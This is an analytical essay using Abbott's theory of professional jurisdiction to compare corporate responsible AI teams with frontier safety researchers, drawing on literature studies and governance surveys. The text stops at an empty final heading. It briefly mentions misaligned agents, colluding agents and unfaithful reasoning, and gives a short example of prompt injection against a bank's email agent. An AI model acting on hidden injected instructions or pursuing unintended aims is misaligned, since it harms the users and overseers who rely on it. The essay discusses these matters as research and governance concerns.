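# How enterprise responsible AI teams and frontier safety researchers divide up AI risk

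## What does it mean for a profession to own a problem?

Two groups of specialists work on mostly different risks of artificial intelligence (AI). One group works inside ordinary companies, such as banks and insurers, and deals with biased decisions, privacy breaches and models that give wrong answers. The other works in and around the companies that build the most capable models, and studies how such models might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Sociologists who study professions have a theory that divisions like this arise because occupations compete to control problems, and that what a group regards as its problem depends partly on whether it can keep other groups from taking it over.

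The first group works on responsible AI teams, the staff in a company, whatever their title, who manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. Many of these companies are deployers, meaning they use an AI system in their own work but another company, the developer, built the underlying model. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) examined this new job through job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviews with fourteen practitioners. It described people who turn best practices for ethical and safe design into something a company can carry out. A manager in such a role gives direction on AI ethics principles across the company, and needs to interpret policy, analyse legal precedents and know AI law. The study also noted that employers and aspiring practitioners did not know what function the roles served.

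The second group, frontier safety researchers, studies severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These researchers work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. They worry most about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. They worry more when a model works as an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, because the model can then act on an unintended aim before anybody checks. Writers in this field consider the stakes very high. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

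The term "responsible AI" can mislead because it doesn't always refer to a corporate team. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses it for a whole research community, including safety researchers, and describes that community's ethics and safety wings as often opposing camps, despite some shared concerns. The community also includes academic AI ethics, which is university research on fairness, accountability and the social harms of AI. Academic AI ethics is separate from corporate responsible AI teams, whose members answer to an employer.

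### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Nobody needs a licence to join either group, so in everyday speech neither would count as a profession. The most influential theory of professional competition, Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), uses a looser definition: "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". Carrigan, in *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*, contrasts this with the older definition, based on long training, formal qualifications and self-regulation. Abbott thought sociologists had spent too much effort on how professions organise themselves and too little on the work they do. His theory therefore centres on jurisdiction, the link between a profession and its work. An occupation has jurisdiction over a kind of problem when it has a recognised claim to diagnose and treat it.

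Abbott split professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. When a patient has a cough, the doctor diagnoses it by gathering the facts considered medically relevant, ignoring the others, and filing the case under a category such as pneumonia. Treatment is the remedy that goes with the category. Inference is the reasoning that links diagnosis to treatment when the link is not obvious, for instance because the patient is allergic to the usual drug or the first course has failed.

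A profession's control over its work depends a good deal on the inference that links diagnosis to treatment. If each diagnosis leads straight to one remedy, an employer can give the job to cheaper staff. Carrigan argues in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link* that professionals risk being replaced if they make this link too routine, but may fail to solve problems well enough to keep their standing if they never make it routine.

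Abstract knowledge lets an occupation redefine its problems and take on new ones. Abbott observed that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, but that neither licences nor codes let an occupation do this. Doctors used their abstract knowledge to take over alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity, describing each as a medical condition with causes and treatments of the kind they already understood. Railroad dispatchers' central task continued in what became operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations. But the dispatchers had never developed their knowledge beyond the railroad, and Carrigan quotes Abbott's judgement that they might have survived if they had done so. A review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, identifies "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas" as what sets professions apart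 in Abbott's definition.

### Claims and settlements

A profession needs more than knowledge to own a problem, because other people have to accept its claim. Abbott named three audiences for that claim. Legislatures and courts can reserve a task for one group by statute or ruling, though such rights take a long time to win or undo. The public can come to assume that certain problems call for a certain kind of expert. In the workplace, claims are much less clear-cut, because people do whatever needs doing, learn from their coworkers, and end up doing tasks that officially belong to someone else. A group can therefore have a firm legal claim to a problem while other staff do most of the work.

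Contests over a problem tend to end in a settlement, a stable arrangement between occupations over who controls a kind of work. Abbott distinguished six:

- Full control: one profession holds the problem against all others, as doctors hold surgery.
- Subordination: one group works under another's direction, as nurses do when they deliver care that doctors have ordered.
- Divided labour: two groups take separate parts of one job, as when an English solicitor prepares a case and a barrister argues it in court.
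- Intellectual control: one group keeps charge of the theory while others practise, as psychiatrists did when psychologists and social workers took up psychotherapy.
- Advisory control: one group interprets or tempers what another does, as when a hospital chaplain helps a patient make sense of a doctor's treatment.
- Division by client: two groups do similar work for different people, as when psychiatrists gave therapy to the well-off and social workers gave it to the poor.

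Only the first of these is ownership in the ordinary sense. The other five are ways of sharing a problem, and in several of them the group that does the daily work has little say in how the problem is defined.

### Vacancies

Abbott treated professions as a system because jurisdiction is exclusive, or at least its holders try to make it so. When one group gains a task, another usually loses it. A vacancy, Abbott's term for work that no occupation effectively controls, arises when a group gives up a task or cannot cover it.

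Vacancies can arise when technology creates new tasks, as computers did, or when incumbents claim more work than they can do. English solicitors held a monopoly on conveyancing, the legal transfer of property, but by the twentieth century they had delegated it to very loosely supervised managing clerks while keeping formal control. Abbott considered this typical of overstretched professions and gave American medicine as the best example.

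When no profession is handling a problem, neighbouring professions may move into the vacancy if their knowledge can be extended to cover it. *The system of professions* gives the recent example of information schools, which grew out of the training of librarians and now teach user experience design, a niche that computer scientists had given up by ignoring it. The newcomers may then neglect their old work, which opens another vacancy. The chain stops when a group takes on the vacant work without giving up any of its own, or when a new occupation forms to do it.

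A harm alone does not create a vacancy in this sense, because professions compete over problems that somebody thinks can be solved. If nobody has described a danger as a piece of work, or nobody will pay to have it treated, it can go unclaimed for a long time.

### How personal problems changed hands

Abbott's book contains a long case study of what it calls personal problems, such as grief, worry, unhappy marriages and the feeling of being unable to cope. In the United States of the mid-nineteenth century, people often took these troubles to the clergy. A minister diagnosed the state of the person's soul and prescribed prayer, counsel and patience. The clergy's claim to these problems was weaker than this suggests, because early pastoral theorists took little interest in the troubles themselves and saw them as aids to salvation.

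After the Civil War, neurologists laid claim to complaints such as fatigue, sleeplessness and anxiety. In 1869 the New York physician George Beard popularised the diagnosis of neurasthenia, which attributed them to an exhausted nervous system. Silas Weir Mitchell, a neurologist who had treated nerve injuries during the war, prescribed a rest cure of lying in bed, heavy feeding and massage. The complaints were much the same as before, but classifying them as nervous disorders changed who could claim to understand them. The weakness in the neurologists' claim was that they could find no nerve damage in most of these patients, so it was unclear why their treatments worked when they did.

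Some of the clergy fought back. The Emmanuel Movement, which began at a Boston church in 1906, offered healing for nervous complaints. Its main book, written by two doctors of divinity and a physician (Worcester, McComb and Coriat, 1908), had gone through nine printings by that December. The churchmen were already making their case in medicine's language, with chapters titled "The Functional Neuroses" and "The Diseases of the Subconscious".

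Psychiatrists came last. Until then they had mostly run asylums, a narrow and rather isolated kind of medicine. Early in the twentieth century, Adolf Meyer and others recast mental illness as a failure to adjust to the circumstances of life, and psychoanalysis supplied a detailed theory of how ordinary unhappiness arises. If insanity is extreme maladjustment, a bad marriage or a persistent worry may be its early stage, which gives psychiatrists a reason to treat it. This is a clear example of a profession using abstract knowledge to annex a problem.

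A profession does not always inherit a problem from the group that handled it before. In *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life*, Abbott (1980) had already used American evidence from 1875 to 1935 to question whether psychiatrists took everyday problems from the clergy at all. Other professionals dealt extensively with such problems in the nineteenth century, and until after the Second World War there were far too few psychiatrists to have displaced anyone in daily practice. When clergy eventually developed theories that addressed everyday problems directly, they drew inspiration from psychiatry.

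Part of the story still holds. The psychiatrists did not see most of the troubled people, but they came to supply the terms in which others, including ministers, understood them. This looks like the settlement called intellectual control. Even a very small group that does little of the work can govern how everyone else does theirs by defining the problem.

### Boundary work and purity

Groups also argue about where their territory ends. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) named this activity boundary work, meaning what members of a field say and do to separate its proper work from other people's. Gieryn studied how scientists distinguish science from everything else in practice, rather than looking for the essential feature that separates them, as philosophers had long done. He found that scientists draw the line differently for different opponents.

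The physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England, is the best example. He described science as practical and based on observable fact when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against engineers, who had built the railways and telegraphs without much help from professors. Gieryn did not think this was dishonest, because science is both, and Tyndall chose whichever side suited the occasion.

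Gieryn argues that boundary work is likely on three kinds of occasion. One is when a profession tries to expand into territory that others hold, as in Tyndall's campaign. Another is when professionals want to keep a monopoly, which they do by casting rivals inside the field as amateurs or frauds. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to the phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull. They kept George Combe, a phrenologist, out of a university chair and the main scientific societies. Physiological psychologists later absorbed some phrenological ideas without admitting the people who held them.

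The remaining occasion is the defence of autonomy, when a group blames outsiders for bad consequences. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that university research had contributed very little to Soviet military strength, and that the leaks came from other sources such as equipment sales and espionage. Yet the same panel told legislators that American technological leadership rested on basic science. The panel separated research from its uses much more firmly when discussing government control than when discussing funding.

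The Emmanuel Movement provoked boundary work of the monopolising kind. In 1909 the article *Mental Healing and the Emmanuel Movement* complained that three academic psychologists had let their names appear among the contributors to the publication *Psychotherapy*. Two of their pieces had already come out, and neither supported the movement's principles. The article objected that an "unreflecting public" would see the names and assume that psychologists endorsed the healers.

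Later research also covers less combative kinds of boundary work. *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2023) adopts a distinction between competitive boundary work, collaborative boundary work, in which groups blur or move the boundaries between them to work together, and configurational boundary work, in which an outsider, such as a hospital manager, rearranges the boundaries for others. The accountants and lawyers it studied, who took up AI tools in England between 2018 and 2020, combined several of these modes at once, so two groups that cooperate may still be protecting their own areas of work.

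The other tool concerns prestige within professions. In a 1981 article, Abbott argued that professionals admire colleagues whose work is pure, meaning free of considerations from outside the profession's own knowledge. A lawyer who writes opinions on points of law for other lawyers ranks above one who handles divorces, where the law is mixed with anger, money and children. The public often gives more honour to those who deal with such messy problems directly. Because professionals care what their peers think, they tend to move away from front-line work, which continually creates vacancies.

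Sandefur compares this argument with a rival view, that lawyers esteem service to powerful clients, which would explain the low rank of divorce work just as well. Liu (2020) argues in *Professional Impurities* that professionals often accommodate or even embrace impure work, and that some impurities may raise their standing while others put it at risk.

### What one would expect of AI risk

Abbott based the theory on the histories of fields such as law, medicine and librarianship, and critics doubt how widely it applies. It can still be tested on AI. If jurisdiction explains the division of AI risk, people's training should predict which problems they see. A privacy lawyer on a responsible AI team should see a new AI system as a privacy problem, a bank's model validator should see a source of numerical error, and a machine learning researcher at a frontier developer should see a training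 process that might go wrong. If people with different training at the same kind of company all end up working on the same risks, then the law, the product and the customers would explain the division better than professional knowledge does.

If the theory is right, there should also be friction where the two groups' work overlaps. AI agents create such an overlap, because a deployer's staff must now supervise systems that might be misaligned. The groups should make rival claims to this work, draw unflattering contrasts with each other and eventually reach some settlement. They could divide the work by client, with frontier safety researchers serving developers and responsible AI teams serving deployers. Or safety researchers could have intellectual control, designing the tests that corporate staff run. Indifference between the groups would count against the theory, because groups that make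 no claim on each other's problems are not competing, and something else must keep them apart.

On Abbott's account, when a risk becomes widely known and somebody will pay to reduce it, people from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity, auditing and law should try to claim the work. If a treatable risk with funding went unclaimed for years, that would be hard to explain on his account. A defender could easily say afterwards that the risk must have been untreatable or that the money was never there, so a test needs evidence of treatability and funding that doesn't depend on whether anyone took the work.

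The purity argument implies that frontier safety researchers will give more credit for general findings about how models behave than for fixing one customer's faulty agent, and that responsible AI teams will prefer writing principles to reviewing a supplier's chatbot. If the people who handle incidents are the ones their peers respect most, the argument fails for this field.

Companies that employ both responsible AI teams and frontier safety researchers offer the closest thing to an experimental test of Abbott's theory. He argues that official lines between professions blur in the workplace, so people who share an employer, a product and a launch date should start doing each other's tasks, whatever their job descriptions say. If the tasks stay as separate within one company as they are between companies, the theory is wrong about what happens at work.

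## How separate are the people who study AI ethics and AI safety?

Two large studies of the literature found that researchers who publish on AI ethics and those who publish on AI safety seldom write papers together or discuss each other's ideas in print. The studies offer weaker evidence that the two groups are at odds. Neither covers corporate responsible AI teams, whose staff mostly don't publish.

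### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They kept the 6,442 matching papers that a language model then classified as mainly about AI ethics or AI safety.

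Each paper's score is its number of safety keyword matches divided by its total safety and ethics matches, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. A score of 1 means a paper is pure safety, and 0 means it is pure ethics. These two groups were almost equal in size, at 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers were mixed. Authors' scores were based on those of their papers, and the network analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

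The main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people on the same side, a share known as homophily. This figure means little without a baseline, because a field made up entirely of safety researchers would score 100%. Roytburg and Miller report that homophily was higher than in two randomised versions of the network, but they don't give the figures for those versions.

Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and 68.2% of the links involving an ethics author went to another ethics author. These percentages agree with the 83.1% exactly if Roytburg and Miller sorted every author into one of two camps, with safety authors holding about 55% of the link ends. Random pairing would then put about 51% of links (0.55² + 0.45²) within a camp and 49% between camps. The actual share between camps was 17%, so these links are roughly a third as common as chance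 would produce.

That is a large gap, but the labelling probably inflates it, because the same papers that link authors also determine their labels. When two people write a safety paper together, it links them and makes both count more as safety authors. If they have only two papers each in the collection, that paper determines about half of each one's label. A fairer baseline would shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate the authors' scores. Roytburg and Miller instead shuffled labels on the finished network, so their baseline leaves out this effect.

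The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results behind this claim are for authors, not papers. Of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore reflects a general pattern in co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than anything specific to ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the share of chains running through the top 1% of authors fell from 58% to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected people, but it also fell to zero in both randomised networks.

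The two fields look less separate over longer co-authorship chains. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected, so ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected to one another than to safety researchers. At seven links, the difference between cross-field and same-field pairs is too small to distinguish from chance.

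### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers by where they appeared instead of by keyword. Their ethics collection is everything published since 2018 at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers with work from individual researchers and from 35 organisations and research groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They built a list of risks and remedies for each field, and one author used both lists to label every paper from its title and abstract.

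The two fields' labels overlap a good deal. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data, malicious use, and how models behave on data unlike their training data. But they usually have different goals when they study the same problem. An ethics researcher who works on explanations tends to ask whether a person affected by an automated decision can understand and contest it, while a safety researcher is more likely to look inside the model for a mechanism that developers could monitor or control. On governance, ethics papers mostly deal with who is liable, and safety papers with how to keep systems technically reliable. Perhaps the most striking overlap Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found is in methods for learning what people value and getting AI systems to act on it.

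Other problems belong almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers study racial disparity, facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying outsiders who tamper with the reward signals an AI agent learns from, groups of AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

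### Disagreement or specialisation

Rare co-authorship between AI ethics and AI safety researchers could reflect a quarrel or an ordinary division of labour, like that between cardiologists and dermatologists, who rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller accept that measuring co-authorship misses influence through reading and citation.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring disagreement. They used a language model to rate the full text of each paper on two four-point scales, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They put 95.4% of papers in a category called disengagement. They describe this category as involving "a deliberate refusal to engage", but a paper only had to score low on both scales to be included, so a paper on noisy training data that never mentions ethics would qualify.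 I think the 95.4% mostly reflects specialisation.

 

The ratings are somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 of them, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they revisited the disputed cases, but they could see the model's reasoning when they did so, which makes the later figures less independent.

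Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, tried to discredit the other field. Ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). Some argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others that talk of future extinction hides harms already happening. *Measuring the Machine* described the two wings as often opposing camps. That may still be true on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, which the collection leaves out. Neither study measured whether the groups compete for money and public attention.

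Papers that engage with the other field discuss whose values an AI system should follow far more than they discuss engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 59 papers that engaged seriously with the other side and also combined the two fields' concerns. About 31% of these dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None dealt with making models robust to attack or unusual inputs, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

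### How much depends on the sorting

Keywords separate these fields imprecisely. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that describes how it validated a method can count as partly safety. On 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the keywords identified 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model then removed many irrelevant papers but did not correct the scores, which still rest on the keywords. Some of the 51% of authors with a mixed record may therefore have used the other field's vocabulary without working in that field.

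Sorting papers by venue has a different weakness, because it counts every FAccT paper as ethics whatever its subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded work that describes itself as "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for overlap. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, although safety researchers often release their newest work that way. Both studies draw heavily on AIES and FAccT for ethics and miss much of what philosophers and lawyers publish in journals. Still, the two studies sorted papers in quite different ways and both found little contact between the fields, so that result probably doesn't depend on either method.

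### Proposals for closing the gap

To bring researchers from the two fields together, Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write jointly, with reviewers from both fields. They also suggest shared benchmarks, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaking and treats groups fairly. The fields would exchange methods too, with ethics auditors using safety researchers' tools for inspecting models.

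Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would start by connecting AI ethics and AI safety through shared problems. They doubt that bridging the two communities or their worldviews is always feasible or even desirable. The communities have different priorities and funders, and a forced merger could dilute lines of inquiry that do better apart. Two researchers can work on the same flawed benchmark without agreeing about the risk of human extinction, and such shared work might bring the communities closer later.

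One shared problem they propose studying is how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, some methods for reducing toxic output from language models have also biased the models against marginalised groups. Another is the collective behaviour of many AI systems, which only six of the papers that engaged with both ethics and safety addressed. The case for starting with shared problems is sensible, but it rests on labels that one person assigned without an independent check, and nobody has yet shown that shared problems lead to lasting collaboration.

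### The people who don't publish

Both studies measure researchers who publish, so the academic split is only indirect evidence about corporate teams. A bank's responsible AI staff write policies, reviews and approvals that stay inside the bank, so they rarely appear in a count of conference papers. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) found comparatively modest engagement with responsible AI even among companies that publish AI research.

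Academic AI ethics is a poor proxy for enterprise responsible AI teams. Academics choose their own questions and can criticise companies in print, while corporate staff have to get a product approved or changed. Some academics want to preserve that difference. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports a survey of the FAccT community in which participants worried about industry influence, and one wanted to limit corporate researchers' role in organising the conference. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, aimed at industry, not AI safety.

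The two groups' priorities also differ. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found four that compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, all of which put privacy first. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, the labels for privacy and data protection risks appear 240 times in total, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions alone.

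Academic AI ethics also includes several kinds of work. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* separates scholars who judge what AI systems do against outside principles, those who try to build values into the systems, and those who study how AI changes practices such as medicine and teaching. The second group's work includes value alignment, which safety researchers also claim as part of their field. Computer scientists do much of this work, so a two-way split between ethics and safety hides an overlap in training.

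Frontier safety researchers are far more visible in the published record because several of their employers publish a lot. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, leaving research on ethics and bias to the universities. These companies may well employ people who work on bias every day, but their work would not show up in a count of papers.

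Most of what is known about corporate practitioners comes from their own accounts. Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Academics helped write 87% of the studies, and people with industry affiliations helped write about 20%. Industry authors may also be researchers rather than practitioners; five of the review's nine authors, for example, work at Microsoft Research.

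Gaps in the research make it hard to compare corporate teams with frontier safety researchers. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, not generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier companies, studies that follow teams over long periods, and more attention to the lawyers, compliance officers and procurement staff who help decide which AI systems a company buys and on what terms. To measure directly how separate the two groups are, researchers would need to track who moves between the two kinds of job and whether reviewers at a company such as a bank ever read a safety evaluation before they approve a model.

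## Who runs responsible AI work in ordinary companies?

Companies that use AI mostly give responsible AI work to departments they already have, such as privacy, legal, compliance or information security, where staff do it alongside their existing jobs. No single department leads the work in much more than a fifth of companies, and the people who lead it can usually advise on products but not stop them.

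### Which departments lead

The most detailed figures come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that trains and certifies people who manage personal data for organisations. The report draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. The questions were about "AI governance", the usual corporate name for managing the risks of AI.

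A newer survey provides a check because it went to business leaders in general. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) ran it with the consultancy McKinsey and published the results in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). According to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026), the survey had a sample of nearly 500 and fieldwork began in December 2025. The survey excluded China.

The table shows the share of organisations in which each function has primary responsibility for AI governance.

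| Function | IAPP, spring 2024 | Stanford HAI, from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | Counted under security |
| Legal | 22% (with compliance) | 6% |
| Security | 5% | 21% (with privacy and fraud) |
| Risk | 4% | 19% (with compliance) |
| IT or engineering | 17% (IT) | 8% (engineering) |
| Data | 10% | 13% |
| Ethics | 6% (with compliance) | 5% (with internal audit) |
| AI-specific roles | No figure | 17% |
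| Nobody | No figure | 5% |

Privacy looks smaller in the newer survey, where a single category covering privacy, cybersecurity and fraud reaches 21%, slightly less than the IAPP reports for privacy alone. Sampling probably explains much of the difference. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) explains that the IAPP sends its governance survey to its own members. A company where engineers run AI governance and nobody works full time on privacy is unlikely to have a member who answers.

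Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged in an interview with AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The article, *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, also reports that 67% of companies give privacy the main responsibility for AI governance. That is three times the figure in the table and is probably a misreading. In the IAPP's one-page summary of the survey, the 67% refers to confidence in complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Among organisations where privacy has primary responsibility, 67% were confident they could comply, compared with 52% of organisations overall.

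The IAPP concludes that privacy departments and ethics and compliance departments are better candidates for the job than IT, because 67% of respondents were confident where privacy led and 74% where ethics and compliance led, against 36% where IT led. This is weak evidence, partly because a privacy professional who answers the survey is often rating their own department when privacy leads. The figure for ethics and compliance also rests on only about thirty organisations, and these are much larger than average (43,460 employees against 24,565), so their confidence may come from having more lawyers.

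In both surveys, departments that deal with law, privacy, security, risk or ethics lead responsible AI work far more often than the engineers and data specialists who build or install the systems. These departments lead in 59% of organisations in the IAPP survey and 51% in the Stanford one.

### How the work reached them

The IAPP published its report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and seven companies contributed accounts of their programmes. Companies tend to describe themselves favourably in such accounts, but the order of events in them is informative.

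At the recruitment company Randstad, legal and data protection staff were the first to notice, in 2018, that machine learning might create legal problems. They brought in the IT department, and together they wrote a set of AI principles in 2019. After the chief technology officer left, the programme gradually moved from IT towards privacy and compliance. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams had worked together on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and in 2022 the company combined them in one AI governance programme. IBM gave responsibility for AI to its Chief Privacy Office, which extended its existing privacy assessment system and later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

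Privacy staff already had a procedure for reviewing new systems before launch, so adding questions about AI to the form was easy. This is roughly how a neighbouring occupation fills a vacancy in Abbott's theory.

The law could explain the same events equally well. In the Stanford survey, 60% of organisations named the GDPR as an influence on their responsible AI decisions, compared with 43% for the EU AI Act. A company that fears a fine has reason to choose the people who already deal with the regulator, whether or not their knowledge suits the problem. We can't tell from the case histories which explanation is right, because privacy staff both had the procedure and dealt with the regulator.

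A new occupation might eventually take over the work from all these departments. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), who heads the IAPP's Washington office, sees "rapid professionalization" in the Stanford report, citing 17% growth in AI-specific governance roles in a year. The underlying chart shows the share of companies where such roles have primary responsibility, not the number of jobs. That share rose from 14% to 17%, and in a survey of about 500 people a change of three percentage points could easily be chance. Risk and compliance departments, which existed long before AI governance, show the clearest gain so far, from 13% to 19%. That change is less likely to be chance if the earlier sample was of similar size.

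Privacy teams took on responsible AI work while short-staffed. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had at least one responsibility beyond privacy. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier. These teams most often lacked technical expertise, and half of respondents expected a budget cut within a year.

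Hiring hasn't matched the need either. Organisations in the 2024 IAPP survey expected to need 9.8 people on average for AI governance over the following year, but only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals. Weakening political support is another concern. In the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 respondents each picked the three most important risks to the governance of digital technology, and the most common choice, at 24%, was a political push to make governance and compliance a lower priority.

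### Keep, learn, redirect, buy

A department with too much work has to decide what to give up. In an opinion article for the IAPP, Troester-Falk, in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, advises privacy professionals to sort AI governance into four groups:

- **Keep** what privacy staff already do, such as checking whether a company may reuse data for a new purpose, reviewing suppliers and assessing whether a system treats groups fairly.
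- **Learn** enough about AI to ask better questions. If a customer asks a company to delete their data, for example, somebody needs to know whether the company trained a model on it, because removing it may then mean retraining the model.
- **Redirect** technical work to other teams. Security staff should test whether attackers can manipulate a model, data scientists should run bias tests, and engineers should build the controls for AI agents.
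- **Buy** tools and outside help that the company can't produce itself, such as software that monitors how a model behaves.

The article gives practical advice, but it also claims jurisdiction for privacy professionals. In Abbott's terms, they would keep much of the diagnosis and hand over much of the treatment. For example, they would decide that a hiring system needs a bias test before launch, and data scientists would choose the measures and run the test.

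That division is hard to maintain, because choosing the measure is part of deciding whether a system is biased. A hiring system can select men and women at equal rates and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. The data scientist who picks one measure over the other decides what counts as bias in that company, and a privacy officer who can't understand the choice no longer controls that decision, even if they still handle the paperwork.

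Troester-Falk supports the claim by arguing that privacy professionals were doing much of this work long before anyone called it AI governance. Some of that history would equally support claims by other professions. For example, a 2016 report by the US Federal Trade Commission examined whether decisions based on big data harmed some groups more than others. The commission applied existing civil rights law, as Troester-Falk notes, so discrimination lawyers could cite the same report to claim the work for themselves.

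Another IAPP publication, *Digital governance in 2026*, says the silos between privacy, cybersecurity, AI, ethics and legal compliance have "effectively collapsed". If so, privacy staff have as good a claim as any other team to all of this work, whereas Troester-Falk's scheme depends on telling the teams apart. The headline of an IAPP analysis published on 30 November 2026 goes further, claiming that "privacy law, not AI law, will govern AI agents". In that case, whoever advises companies on privacy law would have a strong claim to advise them on agents too.

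Troester-Falk concedes that many organisations have only weak teams to receive the redirected work, or none at all. A company may have just a handful of overstretched machine learning engineers and nobody who works on AI security. The privacy team then takes on the work by default.

Suppose a bank connects an AI agent to its email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. A privacy officer can write a policy that requires testing for this, but if the bank has no security staff who know how, the officer may send the supplier a questionnaire instead. The risk would then formally have an owner, but nobody at the bank would have checked whether the attack works.

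None of the four groups includes misalignment. The closest items are controls for AI agents, which the privacy team should redirect to engineers, and monitoring of model behaviour, which the privacy team should buy.

### A certificate for AI governance

The IAPP also wants employers to recognise AI governance as a profession, and sells a certificate in it, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). The IAPP's earlier *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* suggested there would be a market for the certificate, as 60% of respondents said their organisation already had a dedicated AI governance function or expected it to set one up within a year.

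The certificate addresses the workplace, one of Abbott's three audiences for a professional claim. No law requires people who work in AI governance to hold it, so its value depends on whether employers prefer candidates who do. Heather Domin, who heads responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech and holds the certificate, says in the IAPP's 2025 report on the profession that it stands out when recruiting, whether a candidate comes from law, compliance or project management.

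The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) finds that respondents with an IAPP certification, at least 77% of the more than 1,600 surveyed, generally had higher median salaries. The IAPP concedes that this doesn't prove cause and effect, but concludes that employees with more qualifications tend to be more valuable to their organisations. Experience could easily produce the same pattern, since people who have worked in the field longer have had more time to gain both certificates and pay rises.

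In the 2024 governance survey, only 13% of respondents named a lack of professional training or certification as an obstacle to their work, while 49% named a poor understanding of AI and the technologies behind it. Many respondents may already have held a certificate, which would lower the first figure.

Abbott doubted that credentials could do much for an occupation without abstract knowledge of its own. That doubt may apply to responsible AI work, since Troester-Falk observes that privacy professionals studying for the AIGP may recognise much of the underlying approach from their existing work. This makes the certificate easier for them to earn, but it also suggests that holders may still lack the technical knowledge to judge an engineer's answer. Troester-Falk warns against pursuing another credential too soon.

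### How much authority they have

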